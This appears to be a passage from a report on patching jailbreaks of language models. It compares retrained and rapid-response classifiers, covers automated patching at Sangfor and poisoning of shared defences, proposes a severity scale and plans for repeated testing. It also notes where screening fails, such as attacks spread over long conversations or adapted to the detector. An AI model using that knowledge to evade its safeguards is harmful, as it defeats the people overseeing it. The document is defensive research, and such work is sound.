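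With its threshold set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, a detector retrained every week missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2 percent for the fixed detector. After the first month, the retrained detector needed no human labels because it was trained on its own labels for each week's prompts. This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could usually recognise a new one by its resemblance to earlier ones.

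It did much worse on methods it had never seen, catching only 10 and 14 percent of the successful attacks from two automated programs. The researchers also built a monitor that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful question with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. This monitor caught 51 and 79 percent of the same attacks, but it can act only after the model has given a harmful answer.

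The test was easier than real use. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were repeated draws from only 76 prompts on the JailbreakChat website. The researchers dated each prompt's arrival from the day its votes peaked, so the data leave out the period when few people knew about it. They also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. The results are good evidence that developers can keep up with popular jailbreaks, but weak evidence about whether they can keep up with a small group trying to stay ahead of them.

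A developer may not need many examples of a new jailbreak to defend against it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, for the defences to learn from. The best defence, a retrained classifier that screened users' prompts, reduced the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold. It reduced the success rate of altered versions that it had not seen more than 15-fold.

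Without the imitations, the retrained classifier let through an average of 12 percent of the attacks, compared with about 1.3 percent with them. Filters that looked for particular text patterns worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered versions. A similar weakness may explain why slight rewording revived some jailbreaks after OpenAI's November 2023 update.

Anthropic tried the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming of its classifiers. It trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. The people who wrote the later prompts couldn't try to work around the retrained classifier because they had never faced it. Given Nasr and colleagues' results with adaptive attacks, a developer should expect some of that gain to disappear once attackers respond.

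Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, and that flaws requiring a new kind of defence would take weeks or months.

More recent figures come from the Chinese security company Sangfor, which sells a small model that screens the prompts and answers of other companies' chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has handled most of this model's updates since April 2026. For each new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them, and retrain the model, giving most weight to the examples the current version gets wrong. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff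 did it by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the fifteenth, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to staff.

These times leave out part of the patch latency, which begins when someone first uses a jailbreak. Sangfor starts timing when staff begin to confirm the threat, and they need at least 30 examples to start the process. A jailbreak that spreads through a forum will soon supply 30 examples, but a careful attacker who needs only a few dozen answers could be nearly finished by then. Fast retraining therefore works best against the most widely shared techniques. Sangfor's system also handles only single exchanges, so it would not recognise an attack that spreads a task over a long conversation.

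Defenders can pool their fixes, but attackers can then target the sharing system. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write defences against prompt injection and share them between users' installations. Attackers who could read the defences and had up to five tries sometimes got around them, and the system soon closed these gaps. A more troubling possibility is that an attacker could pose as an ordinary user and submit fake attack samples, causing everyone's defences to block harmless requests. CAITLYN requires automated checks and a human review before it distributes anything. Sangfor also keeps a person at the start of its process, partly to make the system harder to corrupt. Such reviews add to patch latency, but removing them would let attackers influence the defences.

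### The cost in false alarms

A developer could stop every jailbreak by blocking every request, so a patch should also be judged by its effect on harmless use. Even a very low rate of false alarms can produce a lot of them. If a service has a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, a detector that catches 99.7 percent of attempts and flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 1,100 alarms a day. About 1,000 of those would be false, so automatically banning everyone it flagged would mostly punish innocent people.

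Training a classifier on jailbreaks about one subject can make it block harmless questions about that subject too. After Anthropic retrained its classifier on the imitations, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5 percent of a set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9 percent. These were graduate-level questions, so the rate for ordinary users would be far lower, but biologists are among the people who could benefit most from the model. Anthropic thinks it could reduce these errors by adding more harmless biology to the training data. The classifier that brought Fable 5 back into service similarly blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

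Sangfor's results show that a patch can also reduce false alarms. Before its update for role-play jailbreaks, the screening model caught 97 percent of the harmful examples but also blocked 67 percent of the harmless ones, apparently because it treated role-play itself as suspicious. After training on harmless role-play as well, it caught slightly more of the harmful examples and blocked fewer than 2 percent of the harmless ones. The model's scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same or improved over six rounds of updates.

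Better classifier design can help even more than better training data. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's later classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the earlier version, and did better in red-teaming. Much of the gain came from checking each answer together with the request that prompted it, and from using a classifier that uses little compute to select conversations for closer review. Developers can therefore sometimes reduce jailbreaks without causing more false alarms, though they may have to choose between the two while an urgent fix is in place.

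Fixing a jailbreak can make a model mishandle similar requests, and overall refusal rates can hide this. *PatchBench* (2026) helps testers measure the problem when the fix alters a model's internal activity. It collects prompts shown to produce harmful answers, so that testers can check whether the fix works and whether the model still handles similar requests properly. Developers could test classifiers in the same way by keeping a set of harmless requests that resemble each jailbreak they have fixed.

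### Scoring a jailbreak as it spreads

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer can't wait for a full risk estimate. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is a quicker way to rank jailbreaks used for hacking. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The scale combines four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

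The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others that the developer has not yet fixed. This rule makes sense when attackers share their work, because a technique that achieves little alone may be the step another attacker needs.

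The rule for discoverability is less satisfactory because its criteria overlap. A technique gets the full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak that a bounty hunter found in an hour and reported privately would qualify for both scores. Assigning the higher score is safer, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop other people from finding the same jailbreak.

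The draft does allow for changes in severity. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score 0, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

A jailbreak's scores should also rise as it spreads. A leak to a private group should raise its discoverability score, and a public post should raise that score to the maximum. If a seller then builds the jailbreak into a service such as Kriminal.ai, its score for ease of weaponization should rise too, because customers no longer need to know how to use the jailbreak themselves. Its level could therefore increase twice without the model changing. Developers should also reassess a jailbreak when a second person reports it independently, since that is direct evidence that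 others can find it.

A developer will often not know how far a technique has spread, so it could publish a range, with one level for what it can confirm and another that assumes the technique is already public. A large gap between the two would be a good reason to fix the jailbreak before it leaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in the systems that security teams use to rank software flaws. One of these, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A similar estimate for jailbreaks could change daily with new evidence from forums and markets, while the severity score would still describe what the jailbreak can do.

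### What continued testing should include

British guidance already recommends that developers keep testing their safeguards, though it isn't binding. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The fourth step is included because safeguards that are adequate at release may become inadequate as new jailbreaks develop. The institute also presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work there, as a way to make safeguard evaluations actionable.

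"Regular" testing could mean weekly or yearly testing. In its 2025 report, Anthropic committed to reassessing whether its safeguards were adequate at least once a year, and to investigating and correcting any significant problem within 30 days of learning about it. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months, so a yearly review is slow by comparison, and most of the protection has to come from its permanent bounty, its monitoring and the 30-day rule. A developer could also require a new test after events such as a public universal jailbreak, a sharp fall in the price of a jailbroken service, or a published attack that works on a similar safeguard.

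The institute recommends that outsiders gather or check the evidence, and Anthropic's experience supports this. Participants in its bounty found no jailbreak that got nearly full answers to every question past an intermediate version of its newer classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a developer that had relied on the bounty alone would have been too confident.

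Repeated tests must also be large to show whether an update has helped. In one comparison, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's older classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to a newer design. The newer rate is less than half the older one, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the two designs were equally strong. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find in the newer system, at 100 hours for the only one found, compared with an average of 27 hours for four in the older system.

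Developers could learn more from each round by keeping the test requests the same and varying what the testers know. One group would have only the information available at release, while the other would also have every technique that had since become public or gone on sale. If only the better-informed group became faster, the cause would be what attackers had learned, and the difference between the groups' times to evade the safeguards would show how much time that knowledge saved. If both groups became faster, an update might have weakened the safeguards.
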